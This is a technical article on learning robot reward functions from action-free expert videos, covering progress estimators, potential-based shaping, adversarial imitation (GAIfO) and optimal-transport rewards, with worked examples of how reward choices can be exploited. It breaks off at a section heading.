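# Learning Reward Functions from Expert Videos Without Actions: Progress Estimators and Their Limits

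## Videos without actions, rewards and the idea of progress

Learning a reward from expert videos is an approach to robot learning in which researchers train a model on recordings of a task done well, then use it to score a robot's own attempts. The videos contain only images, not the motor commands or muscle movements that produced the motion. Most recent methods of this kind build a progress estimator, a model that predicts from images how far a task has advanced, and reward the robot for advancing. The field is called imitation from observation or learning from observation. It draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error.

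### Policies, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the robot observes its situation (the state), picks an action, such as a small movement of the gripper, and arrives in a new state. The learned rule that picks the action is the policy. A rollout is one attempt at the task by that policy, and each step of it brings a number, the reward. The return is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, write it for an episode of T steps as

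return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , up to step T,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its face value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 percent.

The value function gives the return that a robot can expect from each state under a given policy. V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy. If the task is to open a drawer, a state where the gripper holds the handle has a higher value than one where it has closed on air, even though the drawer is still shut in both and the robot may not have received any reward yet. A robot that knew V would hardly need to plan, because it could choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state.

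The simplest reward is a success signal, 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. It is easy to provide, because a person or an image model can check a finished task, but a robot starting from scratch seldom learns from it. Suppose a task has four stages and random movement gets through each of them one time in ten. The first success then takes about 10,000 rollouts, and every failure before it scores zero, including near misses. Real experiments allow far fewer rollouts. Meta-World, the usual test bed, has 50 simulated table-top tasks for a single robot arm, with episodes of at most 500 steps, according to *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026). *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allows 200,000 steps of practice per task, or 400 full-length rollouts. Even when a rollout succeeds, a final signal does not show which actions moved the task forward, which changed nothing and which undid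 earlier progress, as the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

How much a robot loses by training on the success signal alone depends on how capable it is at the start. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results on ten simulated tasks in which training began from large pretrained models, so some early rollouts could be expected to succeed. Training with the success signal alone reached a success rate of 79.9 percent, against 81.0 percent with a progress reward added. The progress reward mainly sped up training, which took 395 rollouts instead of 560 to get most of the way there. On eight real-robot tasks the gap was much wider, 68.0 against 95.2 percent, though that comparison also changed the training method.

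To reward a robot before it completes a task, engineers have traditionally written a formula by hand that rewards reaching, then grasping, then lifting. Training results can depend heavily on how the formula is written. Meta-World has had two sets of these formulas for the same 50 tasks, and McLean and colleagues trained the same algorithms on both. On a set of ten tasks, one algorithm, PaCo, averaged 26.2 percent success with the first set and 73.6 percent with the second. The formulas also require the exact positions of the gripper and objects, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

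### What an expert video leaves out

When an expert guides a robot's arm by hand, the robot can record both states and actions. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the states are joint angles and the actions are joint torques. The robot can learn from these pairs by behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a network to give the expert's action a high probability in each recorded state. A video supplies only the states, so the network has no actions to copy.

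An inverse dynamics model can estimate the missing actions. It takes two consecutive observations and predicts the action that led from one to the other. The robot trains this model on its own practice, where it knows which actions it took, then uses it to label the expert's video and trains a policy to imitate the labelled actions. Liu and colleagues object that the model needs a great deal of practice data, typically gathered in several rounds, and that the data must cover the situations the expert passes through. An untrained robot rarely reaches those situations. If the video shows a human hand, there is no true label, because no gripper command moved the fingers. Two robots can be mismatched in the same way. Burnwal and colleagues point out that a robot with a low speed limit cannot reproduce the actions of a fast one.

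Expert videos lack rewards too, since no frame comes with a score. They all end in success, so a model trained on them has no examples of a dropped ball or a missed handle to learn from, and its scores for such scenes are unreliable. The videos do provide the order of their frames, such as frame 40 coming after frame 30, without any annotation.

### Why later frames should be worth more

Turning the order of video frames into a reward requires assuming that the value rises steadily along an expert's path until the goal. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption openly. It supposes that the true, unknown reward is positive in every state, and takes this to suggest that the value increases along an optimal path. Positive rewards alone do not guarantee this. If a task gives a reward of 1 per step until a fixed end, the value falls as the end approaches because less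 reward remains.

Liu and colleagues take a cleaner approach that starts from a cost. We assume that the task is deterministic, so an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and we leave out discounting for now. Each step has a cost of 1 until the robot reaches the goal, and 0 afterward.

- At the goal there is nothing left to pay, so V = 0.
- One step away, the robot pays 1 and arrives at a state worth 0, so V = −1.
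- Two steps away, it pays 1 and arrives at a state worth −1, so V = −2.

In general V(s) = −n, where n is the smallest number of steps left. An expert who wastes no moves lowers n by one at every step. In a video of T frames, frame t therefore has T − t steps left, and its value is −(T − t). The value rises by 1 with each frame, so it equals the frame number minus a constant. Rescaling it to run from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last gives the usual training label for progress, (t − 1)/(T − 1).

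Discounting turns this line into a curve but keeps the frames in the same order. With n steps left, the next step raises the value by γ^(n − 1). At γ = 0.99, the last step before the goal adds 1, and a step taken 100 steps from the goal adds 0.37. A reward of 1 for success, with no step penalty, ranks the frames the same way. If it arrives at the end of n steps, its discounted value is γ^(n − 1), which also grows as n shrinks.

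The derivation makes two assumptions that real footage only partly satisfies. The first is that the expert takes the shortest path, but a person who pauses to look for a cup spends time without making progress on the task. The second is that an image is enough to identify the state, since the derivation uses states but the model receives images. This fails when the same scene recurs at different stages of a task.

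### Potential-based shaping

Suppose that a progress estimator is available and its scores are good. How should they enter the reward? The classic answer is older than any of these estimators. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing which policy is best. They attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and pay for each move from s to s′ an additional

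F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This addition does not change which policies are optimal. Klassen (2016) sets out the proof in a lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let Q(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q, and regrouping the terms, gives an equation of the same form for the task with the extra reward. The new Q is therefore the old Q minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action does not change. According to the paper's abstract, any other kind of extra reward may produce worse policies unless one assumes more about the task.

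Klassen's slides also show that the most helpful potential is V itself. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, if Φ is minus the number of steps left, a step along the shortest path earns −1 from the task and +1 from the gain in potential, for a total of 0. Standing still earns −1, and a step backwards earns −2, so the robot no longer has to wait until the end of the episode to learn that it made a mistake. If the derivation above holds, estimated progress is the ideal potential up to scale, which is the theoretical case for progress estimators.

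The guarantee comes with a condition at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the extra rewards of a rollout cancel in pairs:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … = Φ(end) − Φ(start).

The intermediate progress values cancel, leaving only the final progress minus the initial progress, so a robot gains nothing by moving away from the goal and back again. But Φ(end) still differs between a rollout that stops halfway and one that finishes, and this difference can affect which policy is chosen. Strict shaping removes it by giving the state after the end a potential of zero. *Event2Reward* (2026) does this and adds the discounted progress difference to the task's own reward. Every rollout from the same start then collects the same total from shaping, so only the success signal determines which policy is best. Strict shaping therefore cannot replace a success signal, because on its own it does not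 favor any policy over another.

Some designers want the preference for rollouts that make more progress. *Tev* (2026), a system for training software agents on long tasks, uses progress differences to score a rollout that completed most of the task above one that made no progress, and it keeps only the requirement that any successful rollout outscore any failed one. Robotics researchers have mostly not insisted on the theorem's guarantee either. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning on robots relied on simpler shaping rewards without it, and the reports of faster learning with potentials came mainly from grid worlds and other small systems.

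### Level rewards and difference rewards

The more obvious way to use a progress score is as the reward itself at every step, called a level reward. A difference reward is the change in estimated progress over one step. The two rewards can rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders.

In a simple example, two policies start at progress 0. Policy A reaches 0.9 on its first step and stays there, for ten steps in total. Policy B progresses evenly and completes the task on its eighth step, which ends the episode. Without discounting, A's level rewards sum to 10 × 0.9 = 9.0, while B's sum to 1/8 + 2/8 + … + 8/8 = 4.5, so A receives twice as much reward as B despite never completing the task. With difference rewards, A receives 0.9 and B receives 1.0.

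| Reward | A hovers at 0.9 | B finishes in eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Level, limit of 10 steps, success ends the episode | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Level, limit of 500 steps, success ends the episode | 450.0 | 4.5 |
| Level, every episode lasts 10 steps | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Level, every episode lasts 500 steps | 450.0 | 496.5 |
| Difference, in all four cases | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Under level rewards, B collects less in total because its rewards stop when it succeeds. If the episode has a fixed length, B keeps collecting 1.0 per step after completing the task, while A keeps collecting 0.9. In this example, B's total overtakes A's once episodes last more than 35 steps, so a fixed length reduces the problem but does not remove it in short episodes.

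Designers have long known that an agent may collect reward by going in circles instead of finishing its task. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports the same behaviour in imitation learning. When the reward is positive at every step, the policy loops near the expert's states and puts off finishing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) works out when looping earns more reward than finishing, assuming a fixed reward for each expert move and zero for any other. A policy that follows the expert to the last step, then alternates between useless and expert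 moves forever, earns more than the expert whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618, and nearly everyone trains with γ close to 1.

Making every reward negative reverses the bias, so the policy learns to end the episode as soon as possible. Jena and colleagues show that it will fail quickly if it can, for example by opening the wrong door. Difference rewards avoid both faults, because hovering earns nothing and losing progress earns a negative reward. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, rewards changes in progress for this reason. Once the bulb is in its socket, it stays there, so a reward for each step with the bulb in place would encourage the robot to wait until time ran out.

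Tan and colleagues argue that plain difference rewards are still flawed when the learner discounts. In an episode that never ends, the discounted sum of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals 1 − γ times the discounted sum of the levels, minus a constant. The difference reward is then equivalent to a level reward, which in their view teaches the robot to stay in a good state. The algebra is right, but the robot can still have reason to make progress. With γ = 0.99, policy B in the example still beats A, by 0.97 to 0.90, and a certain step from 0.9 to 1.0 always increases the return. The problem arises when a step might fail. If the robot is at 0.9 and a failed attempt to finish would permanently reduce progress to 0.5, it can gain 0.1 or lose 0.4. A policy rewarded only for differences should therefore stay at 0.9 unless its chance of success is above 80 percent. With strict shaping and a success signal, the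 attempt is worth making at any chance above zero.

This fits what Tan and colleagues saw on three real-robot tasks, where success averaged 85.0 percent with the strict form and 41.3 percent without it. Without the strict form, the robots reached states that were good enough and stayed there.

Tests in simulation may miss this kind of failure in level rewards, because simulated episodes often have a fixed length. Most of the video studies use the learning algorithm DrQ-v2, introduced in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021). It trains a policy directly from camera images, along with a second network that estimates the value of each action, and randomly shifts the images by a few pixels so that the networks do not overfit to incidental detail. *V-Simba* (2026) calls it the de facto architecture for many recent image-based methods. In DrQ-v2's original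 tests, every episode ran for 1,000 steps. A level reward that does well with fixed-length episodes may do worse on a robot whose episodes stop at success.

### Two families of reward

Methods that learn a reward from expert videos differ first in what they reward. One family rewards resemblance to the expert. Some of these methods train a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the expert's data from the policy's, and reward the policy for moves that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Others align a whole rollout with an expert video and reward a close match. Burnwal and colleagues give the usual formal definition, in which the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the expert visits a situation to how often the policy does. Because that ratio depends on the policy's behaviour, the reward keeps changing while the robot learns.

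The other family of methods rewards the robot for estimated progress. The progress model can be trained on expert videos alone, with the time order of frames as the label, and training can finish before the robot first moves. Liu and colleagues freeze their model at that point.

A reward for progress and a reward for resembling the expert can score the same behavior differently. A robot that opens a drawer with an unusual grip makes progress without looking much like the expert. A robot that holds its gripper beside the handle, in a pose the expert also passed through, resembles the expert but makes no progress. Yang and colleagues combine the two rewards by multiplying a progress score by a term from a discriminator, because they expect a policy to exploit the progress score wherever the expert's videos offer no guidance.

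## Rewarding moves that a classifier takes for the expert's (GAIfO)

A discriminator, a type of classifier, can also supply the whole reward. Torabi, Warnell and Stone presented one such method, GAIfO, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2019). It rewards a robot for moves that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. GAIfO adapts GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). GAIL's discriminator receives a state and the action that followed it. A video contains no actions, so GAIfO's discriminator receives a state and the next state instead. Torabi and colleagues argue that the robot's actions can differ from the expert's as long as they have the same effect on the world.

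The discriminator needs two successive states because a single state may not show what the expert is doing. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of an expert who moves clockwise around a circle. A robot that moves counterclockwise visits the same points equally often, so a discriminator given only single positions cannot distinguish the two, but one given pairs of successive positions can, because each pair shows the direction of movement.

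### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts, and the robot stores each pair of successive states (s, s′).
2. The discriminator D, a neural network with an output between 0 and 1, trains to output 1 for the policy's pairs and 0 for the expert's.
3. Each move of the policy earns the reward −log D(s, s′), which is high when D is close to 0.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of this reward. Torabi and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

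The policy and the discriminator work against each other on one objective:

min over policies, max over D: E_policy[log D(s, s′)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, s′))],

where E is the average over the policy's or the expert's pairs. Suppose that the policy makes a certain move with frequency p and the expert makes it with frequency e. The best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + e) for that move, so the reward equals log(1 + e/p). A move that both make equally often earns log 2, or 0.69. With such a discriminator, the objective is lowest when the policy makes every move exactly as often as the expert.

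Papers differ in which class they label 1. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) labels the expert 1 and writes the reward as −log(1 − D), the same reward as GAIfO's. Torabi and colleagues switch GAIfO's labels in their diagram of the image version. A reader who combines one paper's labels with a formula written for the opposite labels will reward the robot for being unlike the expert.

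Some papers also use a different formula. Let q be the probability that the discriminator assigns to the expert.

| q | −log(1 − q) | log q | log q − log(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | −1.61 | −1.39 |

GAIfO's reward, −log(1 − q), is always positive and therefore favors long episodes. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial imitation with the reward log q, which is always negative and favors short episodes. The difference of the two logarithms, log q − log(1 − q), can be positive or negative. *TAD* (2026), a method for training one robot policy on recordings of another, uses this difference as its reward.

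### From states to images

The basic version of GAIfO works on short lists of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so the video version uses several at a time. The policy receives the current grayscale frame and the three before it. The discriminator receives three frames, one from before the action, one from the moment of the action and one from after it. Both networks also have convolutional layers, which are standard for processing images.

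The discriminator still reduces all these pixels to one number. Burnwal and colleagues describe later versions that try to make better use of the images. One scores small patches separately, so the reward reflects which parts of the scene look like the expert's. Another compresses the frames and then trains the discriminator on the result.

### Resemblance without progress

GAIfO's reward for a move depends on how often the expert and the policy make it, not on when in the task it occurs. Suppose a task has ten stages and the expert spends 10 percent of its time on each. A half-trained policy spends 99 percent of its time on stage one and 1 percent on stage two. An ideal discriminator rewards its stage-one moves with log(1 + 0.10/0.99), about 0.10, and its stage-two moves with log(1 + 0.10/0.01), about 2.40. Training therefore pushes the policy strongly toward spending more time on stage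 two.

If the policy had spent that 1 percent on stage ten, its moves there would also have earned a reward of 2.40. The reward for stage two is high in this example only because the policy seldom gets there, and it will fall as the policy improves. GAIfO can still lead a robot through a whole task, because matching all of the expert's frequencies includes matching those in the final stage. But the robot has to reach a stage by chance before it can earn any reward there, and a higher reward does not mean it is closer to finishing.

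GAIfO does not require the robot to be in step with the expert, which is useful when a task has no end point. Torabi and colleagues compared it with time-contrastive networks (TCN), which reward a robot for looking like the expert at the same time step. TCN did poorly on hopping and walking. Torabi and colleagues suggest that this is because the same poses recur in every stride.

### The original experiments

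Torabi and colleagues trained expert policies in simulation with the true reward and recorded them. They averaged each result over ten training runs and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. With numerical states, GAIfO scored about 1 on two pendulum tasks, balancing and swinging up. Overall, it did about as well as GAIL, even though GAIL also had the expert's actions. In most tasks it scored far higher than TCN and than behavioral cloning from observation (BCO), which infers the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model.

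With images, GAIfO again beat TCN and BCO by a wide margin, but its score stayed below 1. It matched a policy that TRPO had trained from images with the true reward, which suggests that working from images limited the robot's performance more than the learned reward did.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The tasks came from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated problems, and *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues, 2021) points out two problems with using it to test imitation. Many Gym episodes end when the robot falls, so a reward that is always positive teaches it to stay upright whatever the expert does, which may explain some of GAIfO's success at hopping and walking. Gym episodes also start from almost the same position, so the robot hardly has to generalize.

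### When the discriminator is too accurate

A perfect discriminator gives the policy almost no guidance. Suppose an expert always moves its gripper at 10 centimeters per second, and an untrained policy tries 9 and 2. A cutoff at 9.5 separates the expert from the policy without error. A discriminator with this cutoff might give the two attempts probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 of being the expert's, so their rewards would also be about 0.001 and 0.0001. The attempt at 9 is nearly right, but its reward is practically the same as the reward for the attempt at 2. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it gets a higher reward than the alternatives, so the policy hardly changes.

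A less decisive discriminator would help more. If its output rose gradually with speed, it might assign a probability of 0.45 to a faster move and 0.10 to a slower one, giving rewards of 0.60 and 0.11. The policy would then learn to speed up. Changing the formula to log q does not solve the problem, because log q falls towards minus infinity as q approaches 0, and Diwan and colleagues expect the resulting policy updates to be arbitrary.

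Perfect separation is easy to reach in practice. Diwan and colleagues tested it with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a close relative of GAIfO that also classifies pairs of states. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk and paused training after 0.5, 2 and 5 million steps. Each time, they retrained the discriminator against the fixed policy. The discriminator reached 100 percent accuracy within 75 updates, and its scores for the policy's motions fell to zero. In another test, they kept the policy fixed while they continued to train the discriminator, and the policy's rewards varied widely.

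It is not clear why adversarial training works so well under these conditions. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the policy's data may change too fast for the discriminator to become perfect. Their alternative, NEAR, learns a reward from the expert's data before practice begins and does not update it afterward. The fixed reward removes the instability, but on six humanoid motions, NEAR's average pose error was lower than AMP's on one, equal on one and higher on four.

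The clearest evidence that GAIfO itself is unstable comes from Jaegle and colleagues. They used 13 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, each with 1,000-step episodes, and gave each method 1,000 expert recordings of numerical states. They trained GAIfO with and without a gradient penalty, an extra training term that penalizes sharp changes in the discriminator's output between the expert's data and the policy's. The scores below are averages over three training runs, in which the discriminator received either one state or a pair of states as input.

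| Task | Expert | One state, no penalty | One state, penalty | Pair, no penalty | Pair, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid stand | 905.9 | 4.9 | 856.2 | 5.2 | 697.4 |
| Humanoid walk | 809.5 | 1.2 | 798.4 | 1.4 | 792.0 |
| Humanoid run | 736.6 | 0.6 | 683.4 | 0.7 | 676.9 |
| Quadruped run | 962.9 | 952.5 | 952.3 | 168.0 | 951.0 |
| Cheetah run | 930.5 | 607.6 | 921.3 | 5.5 | 920.4 |
| Walker run | 952.1 | 949.5 | 947.6 | 953.7 | 945.4 |

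With the penalty, the humanoid came close to the expert at walking and running, but it learned nothing without it. The original design, which uses pairs of states, was more fragile here and also failed on the cheetah and did badly on the four-legged robot. A pair gives the discriminator twice as many numbers in which to find a difference, yet the second state added little useful information because the states in this suite already include speeds. Jaegle and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength for each domain rather than using one setting throughout.

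The penalty also does not stop the discriminator from using irrelevant details. Jaegle and colleagues added 8 or 16 meaningless binary values to every state and kept them constant within an episode. The expert's recordings contained only a limited set of these patterns, while the robot could encounter any of them. With 8 extra values and 10 patterns in the expert's data, GAIfO with the penalty performed much worse. With 16 values, its performance fell even when the expert's data contained 100 patterns. The discriminator can identify the robot by a pattern that never occurs in the expert's data, however well the robot moves. In a video, it could use the color of a tablecloth in the same way.

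Jaegle and colleagues trace this weakness to the ratio that the discriminator estimates. The frequency of a pair of states is the frequency of the first state times the probability of the second given the first. If the first state never appears in the expert's data, the ratio falls to zero, even if the robot then does exactly the right thing. Their method, FORM, uses only the conditional probability. It trains one model to predict the expert's next observation and another to predict the robot's, and uses the difference between their log probabilities as the reward. FORM still performed well with 8 extra numbers and as few as 10 patterns, but without extra numbers it was only about as good as GAIfO with the penalty.

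### The need for fresh practice data

GAIfO needs a great deal of interaction with the environment because it has to retrain its discriminator whenever the policy changes, and because TRPO learns only from data that the current policy has just collected. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as much interaction as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward. In the humanoid tests of Diwan and colleagues, AMP trained on 60 to 100 million simulated steps per task, hundreds of times the 200,000 that *TimeRewarder* allows, although the tasks are very different.

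One response is to reuse old data. Burnwal and colleagues describe a method whose discriminator compares the expert's moves with the policy's older moves as well as its recent ones. Jaegle and colleagues also trained both the policy and the discriminator on data stored from earlier practice.

*DEALIO* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2021) replaces TRPO with PILQR, which fits a linear model of how actions change the state at each time step. If the cost of a move is a quadratic function of the state and the action, the algorithm can use this model to calculate a better controller directly. A second step, which does not use the model, then corrects for costs that the quadratic form misses.

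GAIfO's discriminator does not fit this scheme because it is an arbitrary neural network and does not take actions as input. DEALIO therefore has the network output the coefficients of a quadratic function of s and s′. The linear model predicts s′ from s and the action, so substituting that prediction for s′ gives a cost function of the state and action. The expert's recordings still don't need to include actions, because the linear model learns only from the robot's own practice data.

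The DEALIO paper tests its method on four simulated tasks, including inserting a peg and opening a door, with 20 expert recordings per task and ten training runs. DEALIO learned from far fewer rollouts than GAIfO and ended with better performance. The comparison may favor DEALIO, however, because PILQR had also trained the experts. The robot's states consisted of 10 to 36 numbers, and each controller works only for a specific starting position and goal. The results show that adversarial imitation can work with far fewer rollouts than GAIfO uses, but not that it can do so from video.

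### Moves that the robot's body cannot make

GAIfO assumes that the robot can reproduce the expert's moves. If the expert moves faster or bends further than the robot can, the discriminator can always tell their moves apart, and its reward draws the policy towards motions that end in a fall. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EF-GAIfO, a method that gives less weight to expert moves that look unlike anything the robot has done.

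To measure this, EF-GAIfO trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the robot's own pairs of states. The network reconstructs familiar moves well and unfamiliar ones badly. EF-GAIfO then runs the expert's moves through it and converts each reconstruction error into a weight f between 0 and 1. With the expert labeled 1, the discriminator's objective becomes

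max over D: E_expert[f · log D(s, s′)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s, s′))].

In terms of the frequencies above, the ideal reward changes from log(1 + e/p) to log(1 + f·e/p). An expert move with a weight of 0 gets a reward of 0, so the reward doesn't encourage the policy to attempt it. As the robot gains experience, more of the expert's moves become familiar and their weights rise.

Takebayashi and colleagues first tried this on a simulated point with a speed limit. In one test, half of the 20 demonstrations followed the path at a permitted speed and the other half were too fast. EF-GAIfO reached the goal in 90 percent of trials, compared with 15 percent for GAIfO. Between iterations 100 and 3,000, the average weight rose from 0.14 to 0.92 for the feasible demonstrations and from 0.02 to 0.14 for the infeasible ones. In a second test, only two of the five demonstrated paths were feasible, and EF-GAIfO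 succeeded in 100 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for GAIfO.

They then trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot to walk to an object and pick it up. People recorded 30 demonstrations with a handheld device and deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot might not manage. With randomly placed objects in simulation, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 85.8 percent of trials and GAIfO in 35.4 percent. When the policies from simulation were run on the real robot, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and GAIfO in 6 of 40.

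The gains are large, but the recordings were trajectories of positions and angles rather than video, and a separate pretrained controller handled the walking. The authors also note that their weights reflect the limits of the robot's body and ignore obstacles and terrain. An unfamiliar move may still be possible, but early in training even the feasible demonstrations had low weights, so the robot received little encouragement to try moves it could have made. In these tests it could start with easier moves and build on them. A task that depends on one unusual move the robot would never make by chance would be a harder test.

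## Rewarding rollouts that line up with an expert video (optimal transport)

Optimal transport methods reward a rollout for resembling an expert video without using a discriminator. They match the rollout's frames to the expert's and reward each rollout frame according to how well it matches. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another with the least total effort. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) compares the rollout's frames to equal piles of dirt and the expert's frames to equal holes. Moving dirt from a pile to a hole takes more effort the less alike the two frames are. The best matching fills every hole with the least total effort.

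### The cheapest matching

A pretrained image network f turns every frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The cost of matching rollout frame oᵢ to expert frame eⱼ is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

c(i, j) = 1 − cos(f(oᵢ), f(eⱼ)).

The cost is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Comparing a rollout of T frames with a video of N frames gives a cost matrix with T rows and N columns.

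A matching μ specifies how much dirt, μ(i, j), goes from pile i to hole j. Each pile holds 1/T of the dirt and each hole has room for 1/N, so every row of μ must sum to 1/T and every column to 1/N. The optimal matching μ* meets both conditions at the lowest total cost, Σ c(i, j) μ(i, j). This lowest cost is the Wasserstein distance between the rollout and the video. The reward for a frame is minus its share of the cost:

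rᵢ = −Σⱼ c(i, j) μ*(i, j).

Without discounting, the rewards of a rollout add up to minus the Wasserstein distance. The rewards are never positive, but a policy cannot avoid them by ending the episode early, because every rollout has the same total mass to transport.

Suppose a robot has to press three buttons from left to right, and the expert video has one frame for each press. The robot presses them in the right order, a little less precisely each time, with these costs:

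| | Expert: left | Expert: middle | Expert: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: left | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Robot: middle | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Robot: right | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The frames can be paired in six ways. The optimal pairing matches each press with the expert's press of the same button, and its transport cost is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.20. The three rewards are −0.033, −0.067 and −0.100.

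Because each hole has limited room, some part of the rollout must be matched to every part of the video. If the robot stays at the middle button, its third frame has the same costs as its second. One of the two still has to fill the hole for the right button, so the total cost rises to 0.23. With unlimited room in each hole, both frames would go to the middle button and the cost would fall to 0.17, making stopping halfway better than finishing. When Dadashi and colleagues removed the limit, performance dropped significantly on three simulated locomotion tasks.

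The stalled rollout also shows that a frame's reward depends on what happens later. If the two identical frames share their cost equally, the second frame's reward is −0.100 instead of −0.067, even though the robot had done the same thing up to that point.

Rollouts in Meta-World often have more than 100 frames, and each one needs a new matching. To save time, most methods add a bonus for entropy, which favors spreading the dirt over many holes. They minimize Σ c(i, j) μ(i, j) − εH(μ), where H(μ) = −Σ μ(i, j) log μ(i, j) and ε sets the size of the bonus. As Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, the solution then has the form

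μ(i, j) = uᵢ · exp(−c(i, j)/ε) · vⱼ.

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors u and v by rescaling the rows to their required sums, then the columns, and repeating until both sets of sums are correct.

This shortcut blurs the matching. With ε = 0.1, 79 percent of the dirt from the robot's middle press goes to the expert's middle press, and the total cost is 0.22. With ε = 1, only 37 percent goes there, and the cost is 0.40. At this setting, the left press gets a lower reward than the middle press, even though the left press matches the video best. A suitable ε therefore depends on how widely the costs vary.

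### From simulated bodies to camera images

The optimal matching can't be computed until the rollout ends. Dadashi and colleagues wanted a reward at every step, so their method, PWIL, matches each new rollout state to the nearest expert states that still have unmatched weight. This greedy matching can be worse than the optimal one. In their example, with three positions on a line, the second rollout state takes the expert state that the third will need, and the total distance is 7 instead of 5.

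Most of their tests used body states and actions. PWIL trained a simulated humanoid to run using only one in every 20 steps of a single recording. They also trained a simulated hand to open a door using images from 25 human demonstrations, without the actions. They measured the distance between frames with a separate network trained to line up the same moments in different recordings. After 1.5 million steps, the hand opened the door consistently, even though the door's position changed in every episode.

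Papagiannis and Li (2020), in *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, object that the error of the greedy matching is hard to quantify, so they use the Sinkhorn algorithm on complete rollouts instead. Because the same move can then earn quite different rewards in different rollouts, they also train the embedding network to place the robot's moves as far as possible from the expert's. This gives the policy a clearer signal, but the reward is again adversarial and keeps changing, as in GAIfO. Their method did about as well as the leading alternatives in simulation, though it too used the expert's actions.

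*Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) brought optimal transport to real robots with a method called ROT. ROT first trains a policy by behavior cloning, then improves it with optimal-transport rewards computed from camera images. This second stage can quickly destroy what the policy has learned, so ROT also keeps the policy close to the cloned one. The weight on this constraint is the share of stored states in which the value network scores the cloned policy's action higher than the current policy's, so it falls as the robot improves.

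On 14 real manipulation tasks, with one demonstration and an hour of practice per task, ROT succeeded in 90.1 percent of trials. The cloned policy alone succeeded in 36.1 percent, and an adversarial method with the same cloning steps as ROT succeeded in 14.6 percent. The gap between ROT and the adversarial method is good evidence for the optimal-transport reward, since both used the same cloning. But cloning requires the expert's actions, so the 90.1 percent does not show how well that reward works with video alone.

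### The order of events disappears

Neither the costs nor the conditions on the matching refer to time. Suppose the robot presses the same three buttons from right to left, just as precisely as before. The rows of the cost matrix change places, but the lowest-cost pairs stay the same. Each press earns the same reward as before, so the robot receives the same total, −0.20, for doing the task backwards. Discounting changes the totals slightly, but only because the less precise presses now come first.

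*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot that goes around a grid in the wrong direction earns the same reward as one that goes the right way. Fu and colleagues point out that a robot that waits and then moves to a new position is also indistinguishable from one that moves there and comes straight back, as long as both spend the same time in each place.

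Robots seldom perform a whole task in reverse. More often, they skip a difficult early step and copy the rest of the expert's movements.

### Learning the early steps first (ADS)

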